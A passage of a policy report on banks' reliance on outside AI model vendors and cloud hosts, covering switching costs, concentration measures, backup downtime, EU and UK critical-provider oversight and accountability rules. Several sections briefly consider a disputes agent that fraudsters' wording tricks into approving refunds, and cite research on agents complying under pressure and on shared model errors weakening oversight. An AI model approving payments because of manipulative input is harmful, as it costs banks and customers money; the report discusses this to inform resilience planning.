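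The firm assesses itself, and a "yes" to the exit plan question doesn't show whether anyone has rehearsed the plan. A bank could also truthfully name a second agent supplier as its alternative when both suppliers rent the same model. The register covers subcontractors that underpin a critical service, so a supervisor could spot the overlap if the bank knows which model its supplier uses.

The FSB's October 2025 report suggests four indicators of substitutability for generative AI:

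- the relative cost and performance of widely used AI services
- the cost of switching between services and the time it takes
- the number of competitive providers of models, hardware, infrastructure and data
- the number of firms using vertically integrated systems, in which one company supplies several layers, such as the model and the computers that run it

Data on cost and performance are the easiest to collect, because public leaderboards rank models on both. But rankings can be fragile. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that reformatting the test questions without changing their meaning changed models' rankings by up to eight places. A supervisor would learn much more from switching time, but only firms that have tried to switch can give a reliable figure.

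The FSB surveyed financial authorities in early 2025 and found little sign that any were assessing in depth whether AI services could be substituted. The 28 responses came from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation. Most of the authorities' own surveys went to financial firms and left out the AI companies, which know more about how often customers leave and how long leaving takes.

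### What has to change with the model

Changing the name of the model in the agent's settings takes a minute. The table shows what else the agent supplier and the bank have to deal with.

| Part of the agent | What they can keep | What they have to redo or check |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The text | Wording that somebody tuned to the old model |
| Tool connections | The bank's systems and permissions | The format of requests, and how the new model uses each tool |
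| Fine-tuning (extra training on a firm's own examples) | The examples, if somebody saved them | The training itself, because its results are in the old model's weights |
| Stored memory | Notes in plain text | Search indexes that depend on the old vendor's software |
| Safety filters | The bank's own limits, such as £250 per refund | The new vendor's filters, which may block different things |
| Tests | Old disputes with known outcomes | Every test, with a person reviewing the failures |
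| Approvals | The bank's policies | Sign-off from risk, legal and data protection staff |

Swapping models can cause errors even when the tool connections work. If the bank's payment system is slow to confirm a refund, the old model might wait, but the new one might request the refund again. The bank would then pay twice unless its systems reject duplicates. A stricter filter might also block some customer complaints because they describe thefts and threats.

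The supplier does most of the technical work, but the bank has to run its own tests and approve the result. The paperwork may take longer than the technical work. In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026* (2026), firms described slow procurement and contract negotiations with outside AI providers. The ten-day exit timetable in the previous section works only because the bank vetted its replacement in advance.

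### How much performance a switch costs

Instructions that work well on one model often work less well on another. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* reviews several studies of this problem. Wang and colleagues (2025) call it "model drifting", where a prompt optimised for one model is not the best one for the next. Cao and colleagues (2024) ranked prompts by how well they worked on each model and found that the rankings agreed only weakly (0.238, where 1 is complete agreement). Voronov and colleagues (2024) found that the best prompt templates did not transfer even between models in the same family.

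Replacing one model with another can cause only a small loss in performance. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested the effect of switching models for the last turn of a conversation. It covered every pairing of nine models, including ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, on 200 conversations per benchmark. On a benchmark of questions about a text, the largest drop the paper highlights was about 0.04, when DeepSeek-v3.2 replaced GPT-5-nano. Switching from Gemini 3 to GPT-5-nano raised the score by about 0.04, perhaps because the weaker model benefited from the stronger one's earlier answers. Switches within the GPT-5 family made almost no difference.

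On a second benchmark, where instructions accumulate over several turns, switching mainly affected how well the models followed the required format and kept track of earlier instructions. Failover could cause the same problem at the bank, since the backup model would take over unfinished disputes along with the first model's notes.

*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) moved agents between three models, GLM, Gemma and DeepSeek, while keeping their saved state the same, and measured how often they complied after being pressured. Compliance differed by 3.3 percentage points between GLM and Gemma and by 2.5 points between Gemma and DeepSeek, but not significantly between GLM and DeepSeek. Reloading an agent on the same model also made no significant difference, so the change of model was responsible. The saved state influenced Gemma most and GLM hardly at all,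 which suggests that a firm's carefully written rules may have much less effect on a new model.

Gemma's baseline compliance was 97.1% and GLM's was 93.8%, a difference of only 3.3 points, but GLM's failure rate was more than double Gemma's, at 6.2% compared with 2.9%. If those rates applied to the bank's 4,000 daily disputes, switching from Gemma to GLM would raise failures from 116 a day to 248. The bank's test on 2,000 old disputes would reveal a gap that large, but in a test on 200 it could easily be due to chance.

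Neither experiment tested an agent on a long business task with real tools, where small differences between models can add up. Suppose a dispute takes 30 steps and any mistake spoils the result. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes 97% of disputes correctly, while one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time finishes 86%. The bank therefore needs to test whole disputes, because a benchmark of single answers could make the two models look interchangeable.

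### Whether different models make the same mistakes

A backup model is most useful if it fails on different cases from the original. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two leaderboards and a job-applicant screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

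Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, finding that models' mistakes grew more alike as the models became more capable. Both studies predate the current models and used multiple-choice questions, which are very different from disputed payments. But they suggest a trade-off, because the model that performs most like the original may also be the most likely to share its faults.

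Faults shared by both models matter little in an outage, but they matter a great deal after a fraud because the wording that fooled the first model may also fool its replacement. The bank's exit plan therefore includes testing the replacement on that wording. Because models can share faults, the bank also shouldn't treat a second model's agreement as proof that the first was right.

### Three vendors and one host

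Suppose that all the agents at a country's banks use models from three invented vendors: Alder with 50% of the agents, Birch with 30% and Cedar with 20%. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared percentage shares. A single provider with the whole market scores 10,000. Here the index is:

50² + 30² + 20² = 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800

But Alder and Birch both run their models on the same host's computers, and Cedar uses another host. Counted by host, the shares are 80% and 20%:

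80² + 20² = 6,400 + 400 = 6,800

A bank that uses Alder and keeps Birch as its backup has two vendors but would lose both if their shared host failed. If all three vendors are in the same country, the index by country is 10,000, and one government could order all of them to cut off foreign customers. The FSB suggests tracking firms' exposure to particular AI providers and to AI services in particular countries or regions.

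The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated, and all three results are far above that. But the index doesn't measure how quickly a bank could switch vendors, and depending on one vendor is tolerable if replacing it takes an hour.

The index also does not show whether the remaining vendors could handle a rush of new customers. If Alder failed and its customers moved to Birch and Cedar in proportion to their existing shares, Birch would go from 30% of the agents to 60% and Cedar from 20% to 40%. Both would immediately need twice their usual computing capacity. Without it, they might slow down or turn requests away, and a backup that had passed every test at one bank could fail when all the banks needed it.

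A bank can also use several vendors without having any backup. Suppose it runs three agents, each on a different vendor's model, and each model is unavailable 1% of the time. If the outages are independent, at least one agent is down almost 3% of the time. Using three vendors instead of one makes it less likely that all three agents stop together, but it doesn't make any individual agent more reliable.

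### What a backup is worth

Suppose the disputes agent can switch automatically between two vendors, each unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both are down at once 0.01% of the time (1% of 1%), or less than an hour a year.

Real outages often have shared causes. Both vendors might use the same host, the same government might restrict both, or the agent supplier's own software might fail. If half of each vendor's downtime comes from a cause that affects both, they are down together for at least 0.5% of the time. The general formula is:

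joint downtime ≈ shared downtime + (separate downtime)²

| Share of each vendor's downtime with a common cause | Both unavailable | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.9 |
| 10% | About 0.11% | 9.5 |
| 50% | About 0.5% | 44 |
| All | 1% | 88 |

If half the downtime is shared, the backup removes only half of the downtime, compared with 99% if the outages were independent. Even a 10% overlap makes joint downtime about ten times as long as it would be with independent outages. The bank would gain more from moving its backup to a separate host than from adding a third vendor on the same host.

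The length of each outage matters as well as the yearly total. The bank can tolerate 44 separate one-hour interruptions much more easily than ten days without a model, but a yearly percentage does not show how long each outage lasted. Outage records also provide little information about withdrawals, which are rare and can last for weeks.

### How dependent financial firms are

The best British evidence comes from the Bank of England and FCA's fourth AI survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Outside companies implemented 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% in 2024, though the regulators warned that differences in respondents and scope limit comparisons between years. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full survey.

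*Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that firms rated only about 7% of their AI systems as highly material, down from 16% in 2024. The 53% of highly material systems that came from outside companies therefore made up about 4% of all the firms' AI systems. The number of highly material systems still grew, so firms depend on outside companies for a larger number of these systems than they did in 2024.

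Few of those systems are likely to resemble the disputes agent. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, but only 2% had broadly autonomous ones. No more than 9% used agents, or expected to within a year, for sensitive work such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. British regulators therefore have some time to ask for tested substitutes before many firms rely on agents for such work.

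Cloud computing is already concentrated. The three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships firms reported. Even if those three had equal shares, the Herfindahl index would be at least 2,080. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the top three in each category accounted for 73% of the cloud providers firms named but only 44% of the model providers. The model figure was 18% in 2022, so concentration among model providers was rising quickly.

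Many firms would struggle to find a hidden overlap between providers. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of AI systems from outside companies, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves, and 81% relied on contracts and vendor assurances. Critical dependencies on outside companies were a high or severe concern for 40% of respondents, and for 63% when they looked one to three years ahead.

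Firms often use more than one model vendor. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76% of industry respondents used OpenAI, 57% used Google and 35% used Anthropic. These figures add up to 168%, so at least a third of respondents used two or more of the three. But if a bank uses one vendor's model to write marketing copy and another's to investigate disputes, that does not give it a tested substitute for either model.

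On 10 September 2026 New York's Department of Financial Services wrote to the firms it regulates about how they assess cybersecurity risk. Pape (2026) reports in *New York tells banks to find their single points of failure* that the department wants firms to identify where several critical functions depend on one provider, a request that was not in its earlier guidance on vendors. The letter creates no new rules but sets the standard that examiners will use, according to WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Risk Assessments* (2026). Firms must already update their assessments every year and after any material change to their cyber risk. The letter lists significant outsourcing arrangements and developments such as frontier AI models as possible examples of such changes.

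The disputes bank could start by listing the agent supplier, model vendor, host and fallback for each critical function, then look for names that appear more than once. It might find that its disputes agent and its stolen-card agent use the same model, and that both exit plans rely on the same 87 borrowed colleagues, who can't do both jobs at once.

*Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI*, an article in Risk.net, reports that the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models are pushing foreign banks to diversify because they fear abruptly losing access to advanced AI. Some European regulators have reportedly raised concerns privately about concentration. A British bank that moves from one American vendor to another gains some protection against an order aimed at a single company, but very little against one aimed at foreign users of all advanced American models.

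### Choosing a fallback

A second vendor's model is usually the easiest fallback to arrange. It costs the bank little while idle and can probably do the whole job. The main expense is maintaining a second set of instructions, tests and approvals. The bank could routinely send 5% of its disputes, or 200 a day, to the second model, so that staff would notice an expired login or a badly worded instruction long before an emergency. Adding more vendors would eventually do more harm than good. The FSB warns that too many providers can make a firm's systems complex and hard to manage.

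Switching to another model from the same vendor is even easier, as the results for the GPT-5 family suggest. This would have been enough in June 2026, when Anthropic's older models stayed available, but it does not help if the vendor fails or suspends the account.

No vendor can withdraw or change an open-weight model that runs on the bank's own computers, so the bank can test one version thoroughly and keep it for years. The FSB cites a 2024 survey by Japan's financial regulator in which firms named open-source options as a way to limit their reliance on particular providers. A government could still forbid the bank from using its copy, and the bank would have to provide the security, filters and repairs that a vendor normally supplies.

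An open-weight model may be less capable than the one it replaces. The FSB reported in October 2025 that closed models generally performed better and were more widely used, although six of the top 25 models on LMArena, a public leaderboard, had open-source licences that July. DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax and Google developed those six, so a bank unwilling to use a Chinese model would have had less choice. Newer models have since come out, and a backup only has to handle disputes well enough, so the bank should test current open-weight models on its old disputes to see whether any are good enough.

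Cost may be a bigger obstacle. Suppose the servers for a large open-weight model cost £800 a day, or £292,000 a year, whether or not the bank uses them. Borrowing 87 colleagues at £200 a day each would cost £174,000 for a ten-day exit and nothing in a year without one. On these invented figures, the servers are cheaper only if the bank expects to need its fallback for more than about 17 days a year. But the bank may not have 87 people to spare, and it could share the servers among several agents or use them for other work. A smaller model would need less hardware, if it could do the job. Renting servers only in an emergency would also be cheaper, but the bank would depend on a host having some free.

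Simpler software is cheap and doesn't need a model. The automatic refund for disputes under £25 would clear 1,600 cases a day, although it can't judge whether a customer's story makes sense. Human staff can, and they can keep working when every AI model is unavailable, but the bank has only 20 investigators.

No fallback has to replace the agent alone. Suppose the bank's open-weight model can reliably handle half of the disputes that the refund rule leaves. The bank could then combine it with the rule and its existing staff:

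| Fallbacks in use | Cases cleared each day | Days until the backlog reaches 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 investigators | 600 | 2.4 |
| Investigators and automatic small refunds | 2,200 | 4.4 |
| Investigators, small refunds and the open-weight model | 3,400 | 13.3 |

With all three, the bank could get through a ten-day exit without borrowing staff, and would have a backlog of about 6,000 cases at the end. The open-weight model makes this possible even though it handles only 30% of disputes. The bank could therefore choose a smaller and cheaper model than it would need to replace the agent completely, as long as the software can identify which disputes to leave for a person.

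## Direct oversight of critical technology providers

The disputes bank can arrange fallbacks for its own agent, but it has little influence over the company that hosts the model. It can't tell how many other banks depend on that host, or how many of them plan to move to the same replacement in an emergency. Financial authorities can find out, and in the EU, Britain and the United States they can also examine some technology companies directly. In the EU and Britain, a company becomes subject to this oversight once the authorities designate it a *critical provider*.

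### Why supervising each bank is not enough

Suppose 30 banks run disputes agents on the same host. Each bank receives 4,000 disputes a day and can tolerate a backlog of 8,000, so it could reasonably accept a two-day outage, even with nobody working on disputes. But a two-day outage of the host would leave 240,000 people across the country waiting, even though no bank would have exceeded its limit.

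One bank could pay to move to another host, but the other 29 would still fail together. The host is also unlikely to redesign its network for a customer that brings in a tiny share of its revenue.

On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, disrupted many financial firms at once. An automated system in AWS's Northern Virginia region had deleted the network address of a database service that many other AWS services use. Recovery took about 15 hours. In Britain, customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland had trouble using their accounts. In the United States, the outage disrupted the payment app Venmo and the trading platforms Coinbase and Robinhood. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* cites the outage as evidence of how deeply British finance depends on a small number of providers. Such a short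 outage is weaker evidence of what a long withdrawal would do.

The EU regulators' first annual report under DORA attributes a third of financial firms' technology failures to outside companies, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). A failure at one bank's small supplier may count as much towards that third as a failure at a shared host, so the figure doesn't show how often many firms fail together.

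### How the EU chooses critical providers

Three EU authorities run the process: the European Banking Authority (EBA) for banks, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) for insurers and pension funds, and ESMA for securities markets. They start with firms' registers of technology contracts. The disputes bank's register might list the host as a subcontractor of its agent supplier, while another bank's register lists the same host as a direct supplier. Neither bank can see the other's register, but the authorities can combine them.

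The authorities then assess each provider against four criteria in Article 31 of DORA:

- how badly a large-scale failure would affect financial services, given the number of firms that use the provider and the value of their assets
- how important those firms are to the financial system, and how much they depend on each other
- how far firms rely on the provider for critical or important functions, either directly or through subcontractors
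- how hard the provider would be to replace

A model vendor could qualify under the third criterion without a contract with any bank, if enough agent suppliers build on its models. According to Springlex's *Preamble Recitals*, a separate EU regulation breaks the criteria into more detailed tests, which the authorities apply in two steps.

A provider that meets the criteria has six weeks to respond before the authorities decide. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) confirms that the first group of providers had this chance to object. Under Advisera's *Article 31*, which reproduces that part of the law, oversight must begin within a month of the notice of designation, and the provider must tell its financial customers about the designation. Financial firms that supply technology to other financial firms are exempt. A bank that sold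 its own model to competitors would therefore not be designated, although its usual supervisor would still oversee it.

The *lead overseer* for each critical provider is whichever of the three authorities covers the firms with the largest share of total assets among the provider's financial customers. For example, if a provider serves banks with €8 trillion of assets, insurers with €3 trillion and fund managers with €1 trillion, the EBA becomes its lead overseer.

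### From an inspection to an order to leave

The lead overseer checks how the provider handles security, incidents, testing and the physical safety of its data centres. It also checks whether customers can move their data and applications elsewhere, which affects whether a bank can use its exit plan. Article 35 of DORA lets the overseer demand information, inspect the provider and recommend changes, such as removing a single point of failure.

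An inspection begins with a formal decision that states its subject, purpose and start date. The provider can challenge the decision in the EU's Court of Justice. A joint team assists the lead overseer. It includes staff from the three EU authorities and from the supervisors of the banks and other firms that use the provider.

If a provider refuses to hand over information or obstructs an inspection, the lead overseer can charge it a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion a year, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day, or roughly €500 million in total. The penalty only enforces cooperation, so a provider that supplies the information and allows the inspections can reject the recommendations without having to pay it.

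The table follows an inspection through to the strongest measure available, using the deadlines in DORA's text on EUR-Lex.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the provider | Lead overseer and the joint team | No fixed limit |
| Recommend changes | Lead overseer | Within 3 months of finishing the inspection |
| Agree to follow them, or explain why not | Critical provider | 60 days |
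| Warn a bank that is not managing the risk | The bank's own supervisor | No fixed limit |
| Order the bank to suspend or end its use of the service | The bank's own supervisor | Within 60 days of the warning |

If the provider doesn't reply, or gives an inadequate explanation, the lead overseer must normally name it publicly. The overseer cannot force the provider to make the changes, and it cannot order a bank to stop using the provider. Only the bank's own supervisor can give that order. The supervisor is the European Central Bank for the euro area's largest banks and usually a national authority for the others. The order applies to the bank, so the provider can keep serving its other customers.

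Under DORA, this is a measure of last resort. Before using it, the supervisor must consider how serious and long-lasting the provider's failings are, whether they were deliberate or negligent, and whether leaving the provider would endanger the bank's own operations. It must also give the bank enough time to use its exit plan. A supervisor will therefore find it hard to order a bank to leave a host the bank cannot do without, and a manager hesitates for the same reason to stop an agent whose work nobody else can do.

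If everyone used the full time allowed, these steps would take about seven months after the inspection, plus the time before the warning and the time the bank needs to leave the provider. The authorities could move faster, but the process is much better suited to a lasting weakness in a provider's systems than to an agent that is currently paying fraudsters.

### The British regime

In Britain, the Treasury decides which companies to designate. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA generally make a recommendation first, but the Treasury can act without one, according to the FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services*. The Treasury then contacts the company, considers the evidence and names it in regulations, as HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties* (2024) explains. The legal test is whether a failure or disruption of the company's services could threaten the stability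 of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury can also remove a company's designation.

The three regulators then oversee the company together. Their rules apply to its "systemic" services, the ones whose disruption could threaten the financial system. For each of these services, the company must:

- map the staff, technology and suppliers that the service depends on
- manage the risks from its own supply chain and from changes to its technology
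- test regularly whether it could keep the service running through severe but plausible disruption
- report serious incidents to the regulators and the affected firms, with an initial report, updates and a final report
- have arrangements for ending the service in an orderly way

For the last of these, the company must be able to help firms move the service elsewhere or take it over themselves, and to return their data and other assets. DORA requires a similar transition period in banks' contracts, but here the regulators' own rules impose the duty on the provider, so a bank doesn't have to negotiate for it.

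If a critical provider closes its entire model-hosting business, and that business is a systemic service, the provider has to help the supplier of the bank's disputes agent, or at least the financial firms it serves directly, to leave in an orderly way. It is much less clear that the rule applies when the provider retires a single model, because the hosting service continues. The bank could still lose the exact model it tested.

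British regulators have a more direct power than the EU's lead overseer. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act, they can direct a critical provider to take or refrain from specific actions. If the provider breaks the rules, they can restrict or ban its services to financial firms. But banning a large cloud host could stop many banks' systems at once, so the regulators could hardly use this power unless the banks had alternative hosting.

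### American examinations

The United States has no equivalent public list. It relies on the Bank Service Company Act, which Congress passed in 1962, when banks were starting to share computers for routine paperwork. If a bank outsources certain work, its federal regulator can regulate and examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The bank must notify the regulator within 30 days of signing the contract or starting the service, whichever comes first.

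The Act covers bookkeeping, accounting, statistical and clerical work, and similar functions. An agent that investigates disputed payments is probably covered, so examiners could examine the agent supplier. They would have a weaker case for examining the model vendor, because it sells a general-purpose model to the supplier and may not know that a bank is using it.

The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency jointly examine large providers. Under a rule they adopted in 2021, a company that provides services covered by the Act must warn affected banks as soon as possible about a computer incident that has seriously disrupted those services for four hours or more, or is likely to. A rule like this could give a bank early notice of an outage, but it would be less useful if a vendor's model was online but making bad decisions.

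The American approach lets regulators examine a small company that works for a bank, even if it would never qualify for a European list. But their power depends on the work a company does for banks, so they have less reason to look at everything else that could interrupt a model.

### The companies designated so far

On 18 November 2025, the EU authorities designated 19 companies as critical technology providers to the financial sector. According to National Technology's *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*, they included AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Bloomberg, IBM, the London Stock Exchange Group, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services. Others run data centres or specialise in financial technology.

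The same day, an outage at Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web traffic, disrupted websites around the world. Cloudflare was not on the list. The law firm Morgan Lewis argues in *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) that some companies left off the list could meet the criteria. It suggests that regulators may be able to watch such companies more closely by examining how the listed providers use subcontractors. The authorities update the list every year.

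Britain took longer. Its regime began on 1 January 2025, but a year later the Treasury still had not designated any providers. The Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises financial policy, published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* on 20 January 2026. The committee accused the regulators of taking a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public and the financial system to potentially serious harm, and recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026.

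The committee's argument is strong for cloud providers, given what happened in October 2025. Its case for overseeing AI companies depends more on what banks do next. If banks connect agents to payments before anyone oversees the vendors, regulators will have to learn about the dependence during an emergency. But few British financial firms have broadly autonomous agents yet, so some AI vendors may not support enough important work to meet the legal test.

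In the government's reply, published on 16 April, the Treasury said it was gathering evidence and expected to make its first designation decisions during the year, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). It did not promise to include AI companies. The Bank of England rejected the "wait-and-see" description, and its Financial Policy Committee asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. Meg Hillier, who chairs the MPs' committee, said she was "perplexed at the apparent inertia shown by the Treasury", as Computer Weekly reported.

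On 10 July, the Treasury announced its first four designations, effective three days later. It chose one company from each of the AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle groups. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) describes all four as global cloud services and technology providers. The Treasury therefore acted on the cloud half of the committee's recommendation but did not designate a dedicated AI company. Rachel Blake, the minister responsible, told the committee by letter to expect further designations as part of a rolling programme (Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026)).

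The EU may be the first to oversee AI vendors directly. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is on the EU list and that there is no timetable for adding them. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, said AI companies had shown interest in joining.

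Under DORA, a vendor can apply to be designated as critical without waiting for the authorities to choose it. It would have to pay fees towards its oversight, in proportion to its turnover. It might still consider this worthwhile if designation reassured cautious banks, or if banks accepted the overseer's work in place of some of their own checks.

### What oversight of a host reaches

Several designated companies run AI models for customers, and some also develop them. The answers below apply the general EU and British powers to a case where the disputes agent uses a vendor's model hosted by a designated company.

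| Question about the model | Can the regulators get an answer or a change from the host? |
|---|---|
| Will it keep running if a data centre fails? | Yes |
| Is there enough computing capacity if another host's customers arrive? | Yes |
| How much warning will the host give before suspending an account? | Yes |
| Can the vendor make the host withdraw the model? | They can ask about the host's contract, but cannot bind the vendor |
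| Will the next version decide disputes differently? | Only if the host knows |
| Can fraudsters trick it into approving refunds? | The host can supply some security information, but the bank has to test its own agent |
| Will the vendor's own API stay available? | Only as far as the API depends on this host |

The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 illustrates the gap. AWS, which hosted the model, had been a critical provider in the EU for seven months. But the American government's order went to Anthropic, so no host, however resilient, could have kept the model available. European regulators could have asked AWS how it planned to restore access, but they had no comparable power over Anthropic's decision to disable the model for everyone.

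Oversight reaches further if the host also makes the model. Regulators can ask Google Cloud about a Google model it sells to banks, including how it tests changes to the service and how much notice it gives before retiring a version. But the EU and British lists cover specific legal entities, and the researchers who train a model may work for a different part of the group in another country.

Designating the vendor itself would add the most where the vendor controls its own supply. The lead overseer could ask whether 60 days is enough notice for a bank to replace a retired model, how the vendor decides to suspend an account, and whether the vendor could serve a sudden rush of customers from a competitor. A bank with no contract with the vendor can't usefully ask these questions. The overseer could also examine the vendor's own API, which some agent suppliers use without going through a designated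 host.

### Foreign parents and the financial boundary

Many of the decisions that affect European banks are made in the United States. Britain has designated four companies, of which one is from Luxembourg, two are Irish and one is British, but all belong to American groups. The fault behind the October 2025 outage was in Virginia. Clancy and Pielichata (2026, *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*) report doubts about how much control EU regulators will have over American cloud providers, even with their European subsidiaries on the list.

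The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) partly addresses the difficulty of overseeing providers based outside the EU. EU financial firms may use a critical provider from outside the EU only if the provider sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of being designated critical. The lead overseer can also inspect premises abroad when it can't get what it needs inside the EU, but only if the provider consents and the foreign authority doesn't object. The US government could therefore block an inspection on its territory if it wanted to keep a model's security details secret.

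In January 2026, the EU and British authorities signed an agreement to cooperate on overseeing critical providers. It should help them share findings and avoid asking the same company for the same test twice. The agreement gives neither side power over a decision by the American government, which could still order a parent company to cut off foreign customers.

The powers are also limited to finance. British rules cover only the resilience of the services that critical providers supply to financial firms. A hospital that uses the same model might benefit if the host adds a backup data centre, but the financial regulators are not responsible for protecting its patients. The FCA stresses that designation is different from authorisation, the approval a bank needs to operate. Designation mainly means that a provider's failure would be dangerous. Banks could mistake it for an endorsement, but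 they remain responsible for checking and managing their own suppliers.

### Resilience and unsafe models

Regulators designed these regimes to keep services running. Suppose the model behind the disputes agent is always available but approves every refund request that contains the fraudsters' wording. The bank would lose money, even though the host would pass a test of whether it could survive a power cut and the vendor, if designated, could report perfect availability.

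The regimes do cover some faults of this kind. DORA's lead overseer can recommend security improvements, and British incident reports cover outages and also serious harm to the integrity or confidentiality of firms' data. If attackers used a flaw in a vendor's systems to alter thousands of banks' records, regulators would have clear grounds to act. A model that gives customers bad advice without damaging any data is a harder case, because the service keeps running and the bank may be the only one that can see the harm.

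Maintaining continuity and preventing misuse can also conflict. Suppose a vendor discovers that its model helps attackers break into payment systems. Withdrawing the model immediately might be the safest response, but hundreds of banks could then lose agents they have no tested way to replace. A regulator focused on continuity would want the vendor to give notice first, while one focused on misuse would want it to act at once.

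Preparation could reduce that conflict. The lead overseer could recommend that a vendor keep an older, safer model available as a temporary replacement and rehearse the switch with its largest financial customers. This would not help if the older model had the same flaw.

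## Who is answerable when another company holds the switch

If a vendor withdraws a model and a bank loses its disputes agent as a result, the bank must still answer to its customers and its regulator. The same is true if the agent pays fraudsters because of a fault that only the vendor can repair. Bank regulators already hold that a firm remains responsible for any function it outsources.

### Responsibility stays with the bank

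Under Article 28 of DORA, a financial firm that buys technology services remains fully responsible, at all times, for meeting its obligations under DORA and financial services law. British rules have the same effect. The PRA and the FCA let a bank give work to a supplier but not its regulatory duties. As *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* explains, the FCA's outsourcing rules also require the bank to make sure that the supplier does three things:

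- disclose any development that could materially affect its ability to do the work
- cooperate with the regulator
- give the bank, its auditors and the regulator access to data and premises

The company responsible to a regulator does not necessarily bear the final cost. If the agent supplier broke its contract, the bank can compensate its customers and then claim the money from the supplier.

Outsourcing rules require a bank to oversee its supplier but not to hold every shutdown switch itself, so the bank can be fully responsible for an agent that only another company can stop. The American market access rule is stricter and requires a broker to keep exclusive control of its trading limits.

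An organisation is unlikely to escape responsibility by blaming its software. The Dutch tax authority used an automated system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument because choosing to use such a system and act on its output carries responsibility.

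### A named person at the bank

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, makes particular people responsible for a firm's duties. Senior managers need the regulators' approval, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine the manager but must show that he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

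The PRA has used the regime in a case about outsourcing. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new system run by SABIS, a sister company, and many customers lost access. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had not made sure TSB got enough assurance that SABIS was ready to run the system.

At the disputes bank, this responsibility would probably fall to the executive in charge of operations and technology. She could not have prevented a vendor from withdrawing its model, but she could have arranged reserve staff and rehearsed the exit plan. If only the supplier can shut down the agent, she or a colleague agreed to that.

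Reasonable steps are harder to define when nobody can fully predict an agent's decisions. The FCA's earlier papers suggested that it would not accept an AI system's autonomy as a defence. Its 2026 Mills Review, on the long-term effects of AI in retail finance, acknowledges that regulators may struggle to identify who is responsible for an AI system's decision. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, the review leaves it to future reform to settle whether autonomy can be a defence.

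### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The agent supplier is the provider of the disputes agent. The model vendor has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model, mainly to document the model and inform the companies that build on it.

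| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that a person can oversee it and interrupt it, using a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt |
| 25 | A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a high-risk purpose | Take on the provider's duties |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people with the authority to oversee the system, monitor it, and suspend its use if it may present a risk |

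Under the wording in the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must suspend an AI system if it has reason to think that normal use may present a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the authorities "without undue delay". An agent that wrongly refused refunds to customers of one ethnic group would trigger these duties, but one that gave the bank's own money to fraudsters probably would not.

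Article 14 should ensure that the deployer has a stop control, but it doesn't specify how much that control must stop. A "safe" halt ought to stop refunds already on their way, like the two in the nine-minute timeline, but the Article doesn't mention payment queues or credentials.

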